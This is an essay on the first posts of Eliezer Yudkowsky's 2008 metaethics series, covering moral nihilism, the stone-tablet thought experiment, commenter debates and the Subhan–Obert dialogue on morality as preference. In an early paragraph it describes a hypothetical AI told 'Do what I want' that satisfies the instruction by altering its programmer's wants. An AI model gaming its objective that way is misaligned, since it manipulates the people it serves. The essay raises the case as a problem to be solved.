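# The opening posts of Yudkowsky's 2008 metaethics series, from "The Moral Void" to "Is Morality Given?"

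## The six posts and the questions they set

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, what if anything makes them true, and how anyone could know them. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to lie to a friend to spare her feelings is doing ordinary ethics, and moves on to metaethics by asking what the word "wrong" refers to, if anything. In June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, began a long series of blog posts on metaethics. In six of the early posts he laid out the problems he meant to solve.

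Yudkowsky, who is not an academic philosopher, came to metaethics from the problem of building an AI. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When the institute published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson, it billed him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI", a term he coined. His *Creating Friendly AI* used the term to mean a benevolent AI, and his *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) used "Friendliness" to name the objective that the AI's builders are trying to reach.

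Anyone who wants to build a benevolent machine has to decide what it should aim at and express that in a form a computer can carry out. Obvious shortcuts go wrong. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a post from later in the series, Yudkowsky imagines giving an AI the principle "Do what I want". If what the programmer wants is hard to supply, the AI can comply more easily by altering him until he wants something plentiful. Most people would call that cheating, but explaining why it is cheating requires a view on how what is right relates to what people happen to want, which is a metaethical question. Later in 2008, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described himself as someone who intended to build an artificial general intelligence but could not yet do so because he lacked a piece of knowledge, which he was trying to find.

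### Order and publication

The posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which Hanson also contributed, and moved in 2009 to LessWrong, the community site that Yudkowsky founded. He wrote fast. Between 20 June and 6 July Yudkowsky (2008) put up seventeen posts in seventeen days, and these six were among them:

- *Heading Toward Morality* (20 June) announces the route.
- *What Would You Do Without Morality?* (29 June) is a page-long thought experiment. Readers are to suppose that moral nihilism, the view that nothing is morally right or wrong, has turned out to be true, and to say what they would do next.
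- *The Moral Void* (30 June) turns the experiment round: suppose there is a morality written into the universe, and it commands something horrible.
- *Moral Complexities* (4 July) is the list of questions.
- *Is Morality Preference?* (5 July) is a dialogue between two invented characters, Subhan, who thinks that morality is a kind of preference, and Obert, who thinks that it is not.
- *Is Morality Given?* (6 July) continues the dialogue, with Obert now on the defensive. Yudkowsky warns at the top that neither man speaks for him.

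The series has four other posts between these six: *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, *Created Already In Motion* and *The Bedrock of Fairness*, which is about strangers who find a pie in a forest and cannot agree on how to divide it. The six are among the first ten of the 38 posts on *Metaethics*, the LessWrong page that collects the series. Yudkowsky did not publish his main answer, *The Meaning of Right*, until 29 July.

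Many later readers know the series only from *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), Yudkowsky's edited and reordered selection of his blog posts, with 333 essays in six parts. The essays on value are in the fifth part, *Mere Goodness*, but *What Would You Do Without Morality?* is the only one of the six posts included there. The next essay in that part is *Changing Your Metaethics*, which came twenty places later in the original order. A few of the posts in between appear elsewhere in *Mere Goodness*, but the list of questions, the two dialogues and *The Meaning of Right* do not. Someone who reads only that part therefore gets the thought experiment without the argument Yudkowsky built on it.

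### From "could" to "should"

*Heading Toward Morality* is a progress report. Yudkowsky had spent the previous weeks on free will and believed he had "dissolved" the confusion around the word "could". To dissolve a question, in his usage, is to explain why it seems to need an answer, in enough detail that nothing is left to ask. He argued, roughly, that a mind making a choice lists possible actions, marks each one as reachable, and compares their outcomes. In his account, the feeling that one could have acted otherwise comes from those marks, which are part of the mind's search, so there is no need to look in physics for an extra property of could-ness. He now proposed to do the same for "should".

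He says that nearly everything he had written in the preceding months was preparation for this. His posts on words and definitions were meant to stop people from settling the matter by decree, for instance by declaring that morality is self-interest "by definition". They also introduced his main tool, the idea that some apparent features of the world are features of how brains represent it. For example, if someone is unsure about a coin, the uncertainty is in the person and not in the coin. Posts on reductionism argued that a universe made only of quarks can still contain things of value. The posts on quantum physics were meant to break the habit of assuming that the universe resembles our intuitive picture of it. Finally, he had warned against two ways of avoiding the question: appealing to a higher "moral truth" that is just as obscure as the word it is supposed to explain, and imagining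 a ghost in the machine, a self that stands outside cause and effect and picks its morality freely.

The post's best-known image is a train to the Friendly AI station. It makes several stops, and a large fraction of the remaining passengers get off at each one. Yudkowsky had written about one of these stops in November 2007, where someone discovers the One Great Moral Principle from which all other values follow and concludes that an AI needs nothing else. In *Fake Utility Functions*, the post that closed that earlier run, he complains of constantly meeting people who know the "amazingly simple utility function" that would make a superintelligence safe. The next stop is dissolving "should".

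Three terms make the warning precise. A utility function U gives each outcome a number, and an agent with that function prefers outcome A to outcome B exactly when U(A) > U(B). A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. People often value their children's company in this way, but rarely money. "Godshatter" is Yudkowsky's word for the terminal values that humans have. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but it produced creatures who mostly do not care about spreading genes. They want food, sex, friendship, music, fairness and much else, each for its own sake. So he expects no single principle, happiness included, to sum up what people value, and a machine that maximized one of these values would sacrifice the rest.

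One reader of the original post argued for the opposite conclusion. Since nothing counts as evidence for one system of values over another, the reader said, Occam's razor favours the simplest, and an engineered mind should have terminal values so few and short that they do not mention human beings. Another reader made a more modest objection years later in *Seq Rerun Heading Toward Morality*, a thread from a group rereading of the posts. This reader argued that people who defend one great principle need not claim that it matches our intuitions. They can hold that many of our intuitions are mistaken, in which case the variety of human desires is no evidence against the principle. The reader added that the philosopher Toby Ord had made a similar point in the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*.

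This modest objection seems right. Godshatter is a claim about psychology, and it refutes a single principle only if our many desires have some authority over what is right. A metaethical theory has to settle whether they do, and as of 20 June 2008 Yudkowsky had not yet offered one. The warning is better supported as advice to engineers, because a builder who is unsure whether the principle or the intuitions are mistaken has good reason not to give a powerful machine the principle alone.

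### Two conditions on an answer

Yudkowsky commits himself in advance to two things. The first comes from AI. A programmer cannot rely on what is "self-evident" or "obvious", because a program that does so will not run. A mind computes every moral judgement it makes, using physical parts, and a theory of morality has to be compatible with that.

He also promises that his theory will add up to moral normality, meaning that it will leave the ordinary, well-attested features of morality in place. A theory of heat that implied that fires are cold would fail this requirement. Yudkowsky says that people who want to rescue children from a burning orphanage will find few moral surprises in his theory, and can carry out the rescue without any metaethics. The stakes become high when an AI has to compute what to do about the fire. He is also writing for people who despair because they think science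 shows the universe to be empty of morality. He thinks their despair is needless and the reasoning behind it confused.

Julian Morrison, a commenter, took all this to mean that Yudkowsky would derive "ought" from "is" with mathematical rigour, making religions and political movements provably false. Yudkowsky said no. He replied that we know where the impulse to save children comes from, and it looks nothing like low-level physics, so nobody should expect to find it in the raw structure of the universe. Morrison then wondered whether any terminal values were independent of our evolutionary history. Yudkowsky distinguished what causes a moral judgement from what justifies it. The cause always lies in how the judging mind is put together, he said, but "evolution is not a justification for anything". He agreed that an alien with a different history might share none of our terminal values, but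 said Morrison was getting ahead of the story.

### The list in *Moral Complexities*

Two weeks later Yudkowsky said that, in his experience, arguments about morality tend to swing between two intuitions. He called them morality-as-preference, the intuition that morality is what people want, and morality-as-given, the intuition that you cannot change morality by changing people. He said he was working up to his own view, and meanwhile he put hard questions to both sides.

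Those who favour morality-as-preference face three groups of questions.

- Why do "I want the pie" and "It is right that I should get the pie" seem to mean different things, and why do people argue for them in different ways? A girl who hears that her brother has had no lunch may well give up the claim that the pie is rightfully hers. She will probably still want it.
- When and why do people change their terminal values? Do the phrases "moral error" and "moral progress" refer to anything, and why would anyone want to change what they want? Think of a man who grew up approving of slavery and came to abhor it. He says that he used to be mistaken. If morality is just what he wants, it is hard to see what he was mistaken about, since he wanted one thing then and wants another now.
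- How does anyone ever do something that they know they shouldn't, or want something that they know is wrong? Someone finds a wallet, keeps the cash and feels guilty all week. The wish to keep the money was evidently the stronger one, yet she does not conclude that keeping it was right. Yudkowsky asks whether morality-as-preference can really add up to moral normality if it has trouble with cases as common as this.

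For morality-as-given there are four.

- Could everybody be wrong about morality, wrong about how to revise their moral beliefs, and wrong about how to choose between ways of revising them, so that the true morality lay wholly outside our frame of reference? If so, how would that differ from coming across a stone tablet that tells you to commit suicide? The stone tablet is the posts' standing image for a moral command found in the universe or in logic with no justification attached. In *Could Anything Be Right?* Yudkowsky says that this question might have shaken his teenage self out of a mistake about morality.
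- How does a world in which a moral claim is true differ from a world in which it is false? If there is no difference, how does anyone perceive the moral facts? A person who doubts that the sky is blue can go outside and look. With a murder, one could record the position of every atom in the alley and still have no reading for wrongness.
- Is it better for people to be happy than sad? If it is, why does morality look so much like godshatter? Parents' love for their children is good by nearly everyone's lights, and it is also just what natural selection would be expected to produce in a species with helpless infants. If morality owes nothing to human nature, the match is a strange coincidence.
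- What is to stop someone from building an alien mind that judges morality differently? Take a mind with utility function U and build a second one with −U. Whenever the first prefers A to B, the second prefers B to A, and both may know all the same facts. Yudkowsky holds that there is no universally compelling argument, meaning one that would persuade every possible mind, so he does not expect any proof to bring the second mind round.

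The two lists of questions follow the two conditions of *Heading Toward Morality* fairly closely. Preferences are easy to place in a universe of quarks, since brains have them, and the questions about morality as preference are mostly about whether ordinary moral talk still makes sense on that view. Morality as given requires no reinterpretation of ordinary moral talk, but it raises questions mostly about where in the universe morality could be and how a brain could learn about it.

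One complaint in the comments was that professional philosophers had long debated these questions, which is true. Aristotle wrote at length on people who act against their own better judgement. The pie question closely resembles an argument that G. E. Moore published in 1903. Moore argued that "good" cannot simply mean "desired", because it still makes sense to ask of anything people desire whether it is good. Yudkowsky's reason for returning to these questions is the one he gave on 20 June, that a person who must write a program cannot stop where the answer feels obvious. That is a fair reason to ask more of a theory, but it does not explain why he names so few of his predecessors. Obert does mention Moore in *Is Morality Given?*. In *The Moral Void*, however, Yudkowsky brings up a young man in Vichy France who must choose between his mother and the Resistance, and does not say that the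 example is Jean-Paul Sartre's.

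## Imagining that nothing is right, or that the wrong thing is

### If nothing were right

*What Would You Do Without Morality?* consists almost entirely of questions about what readers would do if Yudkowsky proved to them that moral nihilism was true. He asks whether they would still tip cabdrivers, whether they would cheat on a partner, and whether they would still drag an unconscious child off the train tracks. He also tries to head off theatrical answers. He points out that there would be no reason to wear black and write gloomy poetry either, and that someone who stayed in bed for lack of a reason to get up would eventually get hungry, eat, and then have to do something else.

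Yudkowsky's sentence "Suppose I proved that all utilities equaled zero" divided the commenters. People could still be hungry, bored or fond of their children if moral claims merely stopped being true, but if all utilities were zero, they would have no preferences at all, not even for eating over starving. One commenter reasoned that such an agent would move at random and look like someone having a seizure. When MinibearRex (2012) reopened the question in *Seq Rerun What Would You Do Without Morality?*, another reader noticed the same problem. Anyone who would still tip the driver because they want to is assigning a higher utility to tipping than to not tipping, so they have not imagined all utilities being zero.

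A numerical example, invented for this report, shows how much the two suppositions differ. In it, each act has a moral score and a desire score, and a person does any act whose two scores add up to more than zero.

| | Moral score plus desire score | Desire score alone | All utilities zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the child | 100 + 15 = 115 | 15 | 0 |
| Make an anonymous gift | 30 − 8 = 22 | −8 | 0 |
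| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both scores count, the person saves the child and makes the gift. Without the moral scores, the person still saves the child but keeps the money. If every utility is zero, all the options tie, so the utilities don't determine what anyone would do. Yudkowsky presumably had the middle column in mind, since the people in his examples still get hungry.

The sum assumes that the desire scores stay the same when the moral scores disappear, meaning that what people want does not depend on what they believe is right. This assumption about psychology may be false.

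### What readers expected of themselves

The most common answer in the comments was that little or nothing would change. Many who gave this answer said they already thought nothing was right or wrong. Others expected to become more selfish. One would have given up a vegan diet and large donations to charity. Another expected to commit rape whenever it seemed possible to get away with it, and insisted that this was not a joke. A few predicted depression or suicide. Several said they would keep the proof secret, either to spare other people or because they relied on other people's decency.

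A commenter called Dynamically Linked did not believe the reassuring answers. If everyone gave up on morality, the commenter wrote, there would surely be more cheating, stealing and murder, but nobody wants to say in public that they would join in. Someone else asked about the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible in Plato's *Republic*. Several people who had said that losing morality would not change them agreed that the ring would. This concedes less than it seems to, because the ring removes the risk of getting caught, while Yudkowsky's supposition leaves the police and the neighbours in place. Dynamically Linked's suspicion is still reasonable, because people are poor judges of what they would do in circumstances they have never met, and they have an obvious motive to flatter themselves.

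Other readers objected to the question. One of them, Woozle, complained in notes on *What Would You Do Without Morality?* that the answer depends on how morality is refuted, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify. Someone who learns that giving to the poor makes them poorer will look for a better way to help, whereas someone who learns that other people have no feelings might stop helping. Yudkowsky's reply to Michael Vassar in the comments supports Woozle. Vassar asked him to imagine an AI built to work out what its maker would want on reflection, and then do it. The AI runs correctly, but however often they rebuild it, it puts on a pretty light show and then does nothing. Yudkowsky said that he had to think about this for a while, and the first thing on his list was to look at the code and find out what had happened.

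### People who stopped believing

Joel Marks, a retired professor of philosophy at the University of New Haven, had defended Kant's ethics in a magazine column for ten years when he lost his belief in right and wrong. Marks explains in *An Amoral Manifesto (Part I)* (2010) that he had come to think moral commands would need a commander, and as an atheist he did not believe in one. The loss shook him badly. He rushed out the first draft of a book about it, almost without leaving the house, because he felt he had to work out whether a life without that belief was possible.

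Marks decided that he could act on his desires without morality. He still argues for vegetarianism because he wants animals not to suffer, and he expects that a world without morality would be no worse than this one once the shock had passed. Critics told him that someone who acts only on desire must be an egoist. In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)*, he replies that this confuses whose desire it is with what the desire is for, since a person can want a neighbour's welfare more than their own.

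Marks's case is good evidence that a person can lose the moral scores and keep many of the desire scores. But he acquired his feelings about animals while he believed that cruelty was wrong, and he was writing only a couple of years after he changed his mind. Someone who had never held that belief might have ended up with different desires. Luke Muehlhauser tells a similar story in *On Being Okay with the Truth*. He was miserable after losing his Christian faith in 2007, and he later reversed his views on metaethics twice, but he kept caring about the poor throughout. However, he never became a nihilist, and he still thought that people have reasons to praise some acts and condemn others.

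Guy Kahane, a philosopher, expects a more thorough loss of belief to do much more damage. In *If Nothing Matters* he considers the view that nothing is good or bad, so that pain is not bad, friendship is not good and nobody has a reason to do anything. He argues that believing this means giving up every particular belief about what is valuable. But what people care about tends to change with their beliefs about what is valuable. A keen bird-watcher who comes to see the hobby as pointless will normally stop caring about it. If we lost all our beliefs about value at once, we would probably stop caring about most of the things we now value. We would still avoid pain and hunger, as animals do, but our principles and long-term projects would fade. Anyone who thinks that life would go on as before must hold that beliefs about value have no effect on what people care about, which is hard to believe.

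Despair would be a mistake too, on his account. If nothing is bad, then it is not bad that nothing matters.

I find the bird-watching example weaker when it comes to the child on the tracks.

People may value the child because they care, rather than the other way round, and the urge to grab a child seems more like flinching from pain than like pursuing a hobby. People also hold contradictory beliefs, so a convinced nihilist might still think that pain is bad outside philosophical discussions. But Kahane's argument applies to the anonymous gift, and to anything else that people do mainly because they think it worthwhile. Yudkowsky chose a case, a child in danger, in which desire depends very little on moral belief.

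Losing only morality might be a smaller loss. Elliott and Isserow (2021), in *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, imagine Alice, who is deciding whether to help her friend Bob carry a sofa upstairs. She wants to do the right thing, but she also likes Bob and does not want people to think her unhelpful, so she would help him even if she stopped believing in morality. But she would lose the small warm feeling she gets from believing she has done right.

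An oracle now offers to tell her, free of charge, whether moral nihilism is true. If nihilism is false, she helps Bob and gets the feeling whether or not she asked. If it is true, she still helps him, but gets the feeling only if she did not ask. Unless she values knowing the truth more than the feeling, she should turn the oracle down. Elliott and Isserow think most people are like Alice, though philosophers may have good reasons to ask.

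They know of no psychological study that directly tests what believing in moral nihilism does to people. Their evidence is indirect. In one experiment, for example, four-year-olds enjoyed a fairy tale more the more harshly the villain suffered, while eight-year-olds, who have usually learned that punishment should be proportionate, enjoyed proportionate punishment most. This suggests that some of our pleasures depend on our moral judgements. If they do, the desire scores would shrink at least a little if the moral scores disappeared.

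### If the wrong thing were right

*The Moral Void* takes up the opposite case, beginning with a question that Yudkowsky once suggested for job interviews at a Friendly AI project: "Would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do?" Applicants who tick "no" must explain when they would not do the right thing, which means admitting that something matters more to them than doing right. Those who tick "yes" must state how right it would have to be, and for how many babies, which means admitting that they might kill because the act was called "right".

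Yudkowsky then turns to Sartre's example of the student torn between his mother and the Resistance. Suppose someone tells the student that both choices are wrong and that he will be to blame whatever he does. He still has to do something, and Yudkowsky asks what you would choose in his place. The student has the moral verdict but still hasn't decided, so deciding what to do evidently involves more than learning the verdict.

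Yudkowsky then notes that nobody had answered the day before that, without morality, they would try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Some people who misunderstand evolutionary psychology think that morality amounts to this. He sees no reason to bother with it if it isn't moral, since it helps nobody and the sperm and egg donations involved would not be much fun. He makes the same point about people who find the meaning of life in some grand trend of the universe. They follow the trend only because they believe it is moral, whereas most people would pull the child off the tracks whether or not they believed it was moral.

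This works well for finding out what people care about. It is less reliable as a test of moral theories, because plenty of ordinary morality would fail it. The anonymous gift in the table fails, and so might a promise that is tedious to keep, made to someone who has since died, yet few people would conclude that they had never been obliged to keep it.

### Moral off-switches

Yudkowsky next worries that people will drop their ordinary moral reactions if someone says the right word. His main evidence is a 1966 study in which the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren, aged eight to fourteen, the biblical account of the conquest of Jericho, in which Joshua's army kills everyone in the city, young and old, along with the animals. Tamarin asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. By Yudkowsky's figures, 66% of the children approved, 8% partly disapproved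 and 26% totally disapproved. A control group of 168 children heard the same story about a "General Lin" in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago. Only 7% of them approved, while 18% partly disapproved and 75% totally disapproved.

Yudkowsky concludes that the word "God" is enough to switch off a child's morality. The comparison cannot establish that, because the control story changes the nation as well as the deity. To an Israeli child, Joshua is a hero of their own people and General Lin is a foreigner, so loyalty to their own side could explain some or all of the gap. Separating the two explanations would take two more groups of children, one hearing about an Israelite general who acts without God's approval and the other about a General Lin who obeys a god. A commenter also pointed out that children have good reason to defer to authority on matters they do not understand. Such deference usually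 serves them well, as when a child looks both ways before crossing the road because a parent said so.

Yudkowsky's other example is Leon Kass, of the US President's Council on Bioethics. He accuses Kass of being happy to let people die so long as it is "natural". The accusation seems unfair, because a commenter who looked for evidence found an interview in which Kass worried about much longer lifespans but saw both sides, and opposed regulating research on ageing.

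The examples are weak, but the argument does not depend on them. Yudkowsky suggests that "morality" could be an off-switch too. He asks readers who believe that there is a stone tablet to imagine seeing it and finding that it reads "Pain Is Good". He then asks what they would have wished to find there, rather than whether they would obey. Would they want the tablet to require people to die of old age, or to let them live as long as they like? He also asks what readers would put on the tablet if they could write it themselves, and suggests, "Maybe you should just do that?"

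The "void" of the title is Yudkowsky's term for "a virtue which is nameless", not for the abyss of a meaningless universe, which he finds surprisingly shallow. He leaves empty the place where other people put a final principle, and he explains why by analogy with rationality. To reason well, he thinks, you must care about something more than you care about being "rational", or you will stick to a method you think of as rational even when it makes you fail. Likewise in morality, someone who cares about the child more than about any theory of why children matter can notice when the theory has gone wrong.

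### "Why should you even listen?"

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky's argument made no sense. If an external morality tells you to kill, he had written, "why should you even listen?" A commenter called Unknown replied that this amounts to asking why you should do what you should do. Unknown argued that if killing babies really were right, one ought to do it, just as anyone who found out that two and two make five ought to admit it, and that someone who refuses is rejecting a proof because they dislike the conclusion. Another commenter said that people faced with the tablet would decide their intuition about pain was wrong, as other intuitions had been, and that this is how people correct their moral mistakes. A third reminded Yudkowsky that he had been telling readers to "shut up and multiply", meaning to trust arithmetic over feeling when many lives are at stake, and asked how that differed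 from an off-switch.

Part of the answer is that a bare inscription on a tablet, unlike a proof, gives you no steps to check. One commenter imagined a tablet that lists surprising theorems without any working, and nobody would be obliged to believe those either. If an inscription about whether pain is good contradicts my own experience, the inscription is more likely to be wrong.

This deals with a tablet that merely claims to be the true morality. Yudkowsky supposes something stronger, that the tablet is right. "Should" can then mean whatever the tablet requires, or it can be the word people use when they settle what to do. In the first sense, "why do what you should?" is a real question, and the case of Sartre's student has already shown that a verdict can leave a decision open. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane makes a similar point in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026).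 Timothy Williamson holds that we know many moral truths that do not depend on our minds, and Clarke-Doane argues that even if Williamson is right, knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

This seems to be the best reply available, but it applies just as well to a tablet that tells people to rescue children, so it supports kindness no more than cruelty. Yudkowsky suggests that you do what you would have written on the tablet. Another commenter objects that a psychopath could write a tablet too, and the reply doesn't answer that objection. Yudkowsky has a good argument that a command would not have authority over us merely because it was written into the universe, but he has not yet explained what would give it authority.

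Some people who believe in moral truth would also deny that there could be such a tablet. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, thought that the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it. On that view, "Pain Is Good" could no more be a moral truth than "seven is even" could be a truth of arithmetic. The question was important to Parfit, who had earlier held, according to a review of *On What Matters Volume III* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that nothing would matter unless rival accounts of morality were mistaken. The tablet is a problem mainly for people who think that morality comes from outside us and could have had any content.

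### Readers of a real tablet

Some people do believe that they have read the tablet, and wish it were different. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, which links to *The Moral Void*, reports that many of the philosopher's friends believe in an objective morality that requires them to maximise total happiness. They therefore accept the repugnant conclusion, that for any utopia there is a better world containing only an enormous number of creatures, lizards in Carlsmith's version, whose lives are barely worth living. His friends would much rather have the utopia, and say they would choose it if they were free to, but they believe they have a duty to choose the lizards.

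Yudkowsky would presumably advise them to choose the utopia. Carlsmith agrees that nobody who rejects objective morality has to choose the lizards, but he is interested in how such a person would then deal with conflicting moral beliefs. Most people think that they must not let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that they may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally important difference between the two cases. These three claims cannot all be true. If there is an objective morality, at least one of them is false, and it makes sense to try to find out which. An anti-realist, who thinks there is no such morality to discover, might ignore the inconsistency and buy the suit.

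Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the shrug may be justified. The natural reason to build a simple, consistent moral theory is to get closer to the moral truth, and if there is no such truth, there may be no reason to build one. Carlsmith wants to resist this conclusion and considers two replies: some people just like their values to be consistent, and inconsistent people can be led through a series of trades that leaves them poorer. He finds neither reply sufficient and looks for a better one in a second essay.

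Yudkowsky also mentions an obvious objection to doing whatever seems right to you in each case, which is that a slaveholder could have said the same. An anti-realist who uses this objection has to explain what the slaveholder was wrong about. Yudkowsky has to explain it too, because a slaveholder asked what he would like to find on the tablet could easily have answered that slavery is right.

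## The case for morality as preference

Subhan, one of the two speakers in *Is Morality Preference?*, would say that the slaveholder differed from us only in what he wanted. Subhan argues that once we have talked about what people want, there is no separate thing called "morality" left to discuss. Obert, the other speaker, disagrees. Their names suggest "subjective" and "objective", but Yudkowsky warns in *Is Morality Given?* that neither speaks for him. Two days before *Is Morality Preference?*, Yudkowsky (2008) had explored the dispute in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, using the three strangers and their pie. Yancy holds that only equal shares are fair, Zaire wants half because he is hungry, and Xannon tries to average everyone's opinion of what is fair.

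### Wanting pie and having a right to it

Obert begins with a man who asks for a slice of pie. There is no reason to doubt the man if he says he wants some, but there may be plenty of reason to doubt him if he says it is right that he should get some, so the two statements seem to mean different things.

Subhan translates "It is right for me to get some pie" as a claim that the listener wants the speaker to have a slice. Obert asks why he should need anyone to tell him what he wants. Subhan replies that people do not automatically know everything that follows from their own wants. For example, Obert wants the hungry to be fed, but may not have noticed that this slice would feed someone hungry.

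People do remind each other of their values in this way, and charities depend on it. But the translation has strange results. Suppose the man makes the same request for the same slice to two people, and only the first cares about the hungry. On Subhan's account, what he says is true when he says it to the first person and false when he says it to the second. The second person could also refute him by saying, "I've thought about it, and I don't want you to have any." Most people would say this reply misses the point of the request.

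Obert objects that a man who is refused pie will feel indignant, which is odd if he was only giving a reminder. Subhan first attributes this to frustration at not getting any pie. Obert finds that unrealistic, since people don't feel morally wronged by a door that sticks. Subhan then suggests that indignation could have evolved as a display, to warn the person who refuses that offending the tribe has consequences and to remind onlookers that they too may want the hungry fed. By his account, the refusal breaks a social norm, which is a widely shared want.

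This may well be why people feel indignant, but it doesn't explain what they are claiming. Natural selection may have given us a fear of snakes because snakes killed some of our ancestors' rivals, but someone who shouts "snake!" is still talking about a snake.

One reader proposed a better version, in which "it is right that you do X" is a warning that if you don't, the speaker will class you as someone who fails to cooperate, and may tell the others. Our ancestors needed to avoid being shunned by their tribe, so they would have learned to take such warnings seriously. This explains the indignation. It also explains why one person can't make an act right just by deciding that it is, since a shared standard is useful only if everybody applies it. It doesn't as easily explain people whose sense of what is right sets them against everyone around them.

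### Duty against desire

Obert says people distinguish between desire and morality even in their own heads, as when someone thinks, "I want X, but the right thing to do is Y." Subhan sees this as a conflict between two wants, such as wanting to eat a pie and wanting to feed the hungry. The person knows that society shares the second want, but may act on either.

Obert brings up a German who hides Jews in the basement during the Second World War, against the wishes of society. Subhan replies that people don't always take their neighbours as their group, and the rescuer may identify with "good Christians" or "humanitarians". Obert thinks the reverse, that people choose their group by looking for others who share their moral beliefs. They agree that an experiment might settle the question, and Obert is willing to bet on the result.

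The bet would settle less than it seems to, because Subhan also says that the rescuer's desire to preserve life is still *his* desire, even if he defies everyone he thinks of as his own people. But Subhan had explained what is special about moral claims by saying that society shares the wants behind them, and he can't say that about a want that sets someone against society. Obert notices this and replies that the rescuer may dearly wish to stay out of it and keep his family safe, and still think that he has a duty to hide the Jews. Obert adds that someone floating alone in a spacesuit, a thousand light-years from anyone else, could feel the same difference between desire and duty.

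Subhan now suggests that a duty is just a want with a different emotional flavour. That flavour can't be unpleasantness, because a rescuer who is glad to help has the same duty as one who is terrified. Bortolotti and Jefferson (2016), in *Moral Preferences*, argue that people can satisfy their preferences while living up to their moral standards, and that acting morally need not involve self-sacrifice. Obert touches on this when he wonders whether it is more heroic to do one's duty eagerly or reluctantly, though he would simply count the lives saved.

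Obert then offers another distinction between preference and morality, which is that we can order a different pizza topping today without guilt, but we cannot choose to make murder a good thing. Subhan answers with Schopenhauer's remark that a man can do as he wills, but not will as he wills. Nobody can decide to make salad taste better than cheeseburgers, or decide not to dislike murder.

This is a good reply to Obert, since plenty of ordinary wants are outside our control too. Some readers objected that tastes can be changed. One recommended eating cheeseburgers laced with something that makes you vomit, at half a dozen random times over the next week. But Subhan only said that you can't change a taste by deciding to, and this method takes a week of conditioning. Another reader doubted that guilt separates morality from the rest of what we want, because people also feel something like guilt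 about nonmoral choices, such as taking up plumbing instead of the piano.

In his reply, Subhan doesn't consider what would follow if the change succeeded. Someone who trains himself to prefer salad gets a nicer lunch, but if he trained himself to enjoy cruelty, hardly anyone would say that his cruelty had become better.

### Changing what you want

Subhan says that people occasionally change their values, and that values are easier to change than tastes in food. Obert calls such a change updating one's beliefs about morality, and asks why anybody would *want* to change what they want.

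Subhan gives several explanations for why people's morality seems to change. People may just find that their wants have changed, because brains change. They may have been mistaken about what they wanted. Society may have changed around them. But he thinks that most apparent changes of morality are not changes in terminal values. A man who favours communism because he wants higher living standards may keep that goal but turn against communism after looking closely at the history of Russia and concluding that it is a poor way to raise them.

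Utility functions make the distinction exact. To rate an act, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and adds up the results. Suppose, with numbers invented for this report, that the man gives prosperity a utility of 10 and poverty a utility of 0. At first he thinks communism has a 70% chance of bringing prosperity and the alternative has a 50% chance, so communism scores 7 and the alternative 5. After reading about Russia, he lowers the 70% to 20%, which reduces communism's score to 2. He now favors the alternative, although his utilities haven't changed.

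Subhan challenges Obert to find a case where the utilities themselves change. Obert gives the example of someone who disapproves of premarital sex because God forbids it, then stops believing in God and comes to approve of it. He specifies that this person was not just afraid of hell, but believed that God could decide what was right or knew what was right. Subhan dismisses the case as confusion about God. The example seems to support Subhan's view, because a person who trusted God as an adviser on right and wrong has changed a belief about the adviser rather than a utility.

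Obert's stronger example is a man from a society that practises female circumcision. He and Obert could agree about everything that happens to the woman and still disagree, because her happiness is not a terminal value for him. In the notation above, they assign the same probabilities, but the man assigns a value of zero where Obert assigns a large negative one. Obert also cites the Old Testament, which he says punishes a woman with death for wearing men's clothes without explaining how this benefits women. Deuteronomy forbids the clothes and calls wearing them an abomination, but it doesn't prescribe death. Obert is right that the verse doesn't mention women's welfare.

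Subhan asks, "So they wanted different things than you; what of it?" Obert replies that this is why he cannot accept the view. Women got the vote, he argues, because people said that their society was doing women a great wrong, not that they personally would prefer to treat women better. Someone who calls a practice wrong has to justify the claim, whereas someone who states a preference can end the discussion there. Subhan doubts that people's underlying feelings have changed much. He says that modern politicians appeal to empathy for those who suffer, and that the ancient Greeks had empathy too, but their speakers invoked it less often.

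Obert's best argument in the dialogue is about slavery. If it is wrong to enslave you, your family and your friends, how can it be right to enslave people of a different colour? People have found this hard to answer, but Obert says that if morality were only preference, the answer would be easy: "I just like my own family better." Subhan accuses him of appealing to consequences, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because it would be unpleasant if true. Obert denies this and says he is pointing out that people reason about right and wrong in a way that they do not reason about likes and dislikes, since nobody has to explain why they like plums but not pears.

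Subhan answers that humans probably have an instinct for fairness, a sense that the tribe should have the same rules for everyone. This is a better answer than Obert allows. If I want, among other things, like cases to be treated alike, then saying that I prefer my family does not answer the question about colour, because it leaves that want unsatisfied. But the argument now applies only to people who have that want. Obert denies that fairness is an instinct and credits three thousand years of moral philosophy. Subhan replies that this too could be tested.

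The fairness instinct also helps with Obert's question about why anyone would want to change. Someone who cares only about his family has no reason, given his current values, to listen to an argument that would make him care about strangers, since he would then spend on strangers what he could have spent on his children. To want to change, he needs another desire, such as a desire for fairness, that conflicts with caring only about his family. One reader saw no mystery here, arguing that our genes gave us many desires besides spreading genes, and that we would have values that respond to argument if people with such values left more descendants. That explains how such a person could change, but not what he would gain from changing.

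### Progress on a random path

Obert lists free speech, democracy, the end of slavery and street protests against wars, and asks whether Subhan sees these only as brains changing what they want. Subhan replies that if you wander at random and compare each past position with your present one, you will see continuous "advancement" towards the present.

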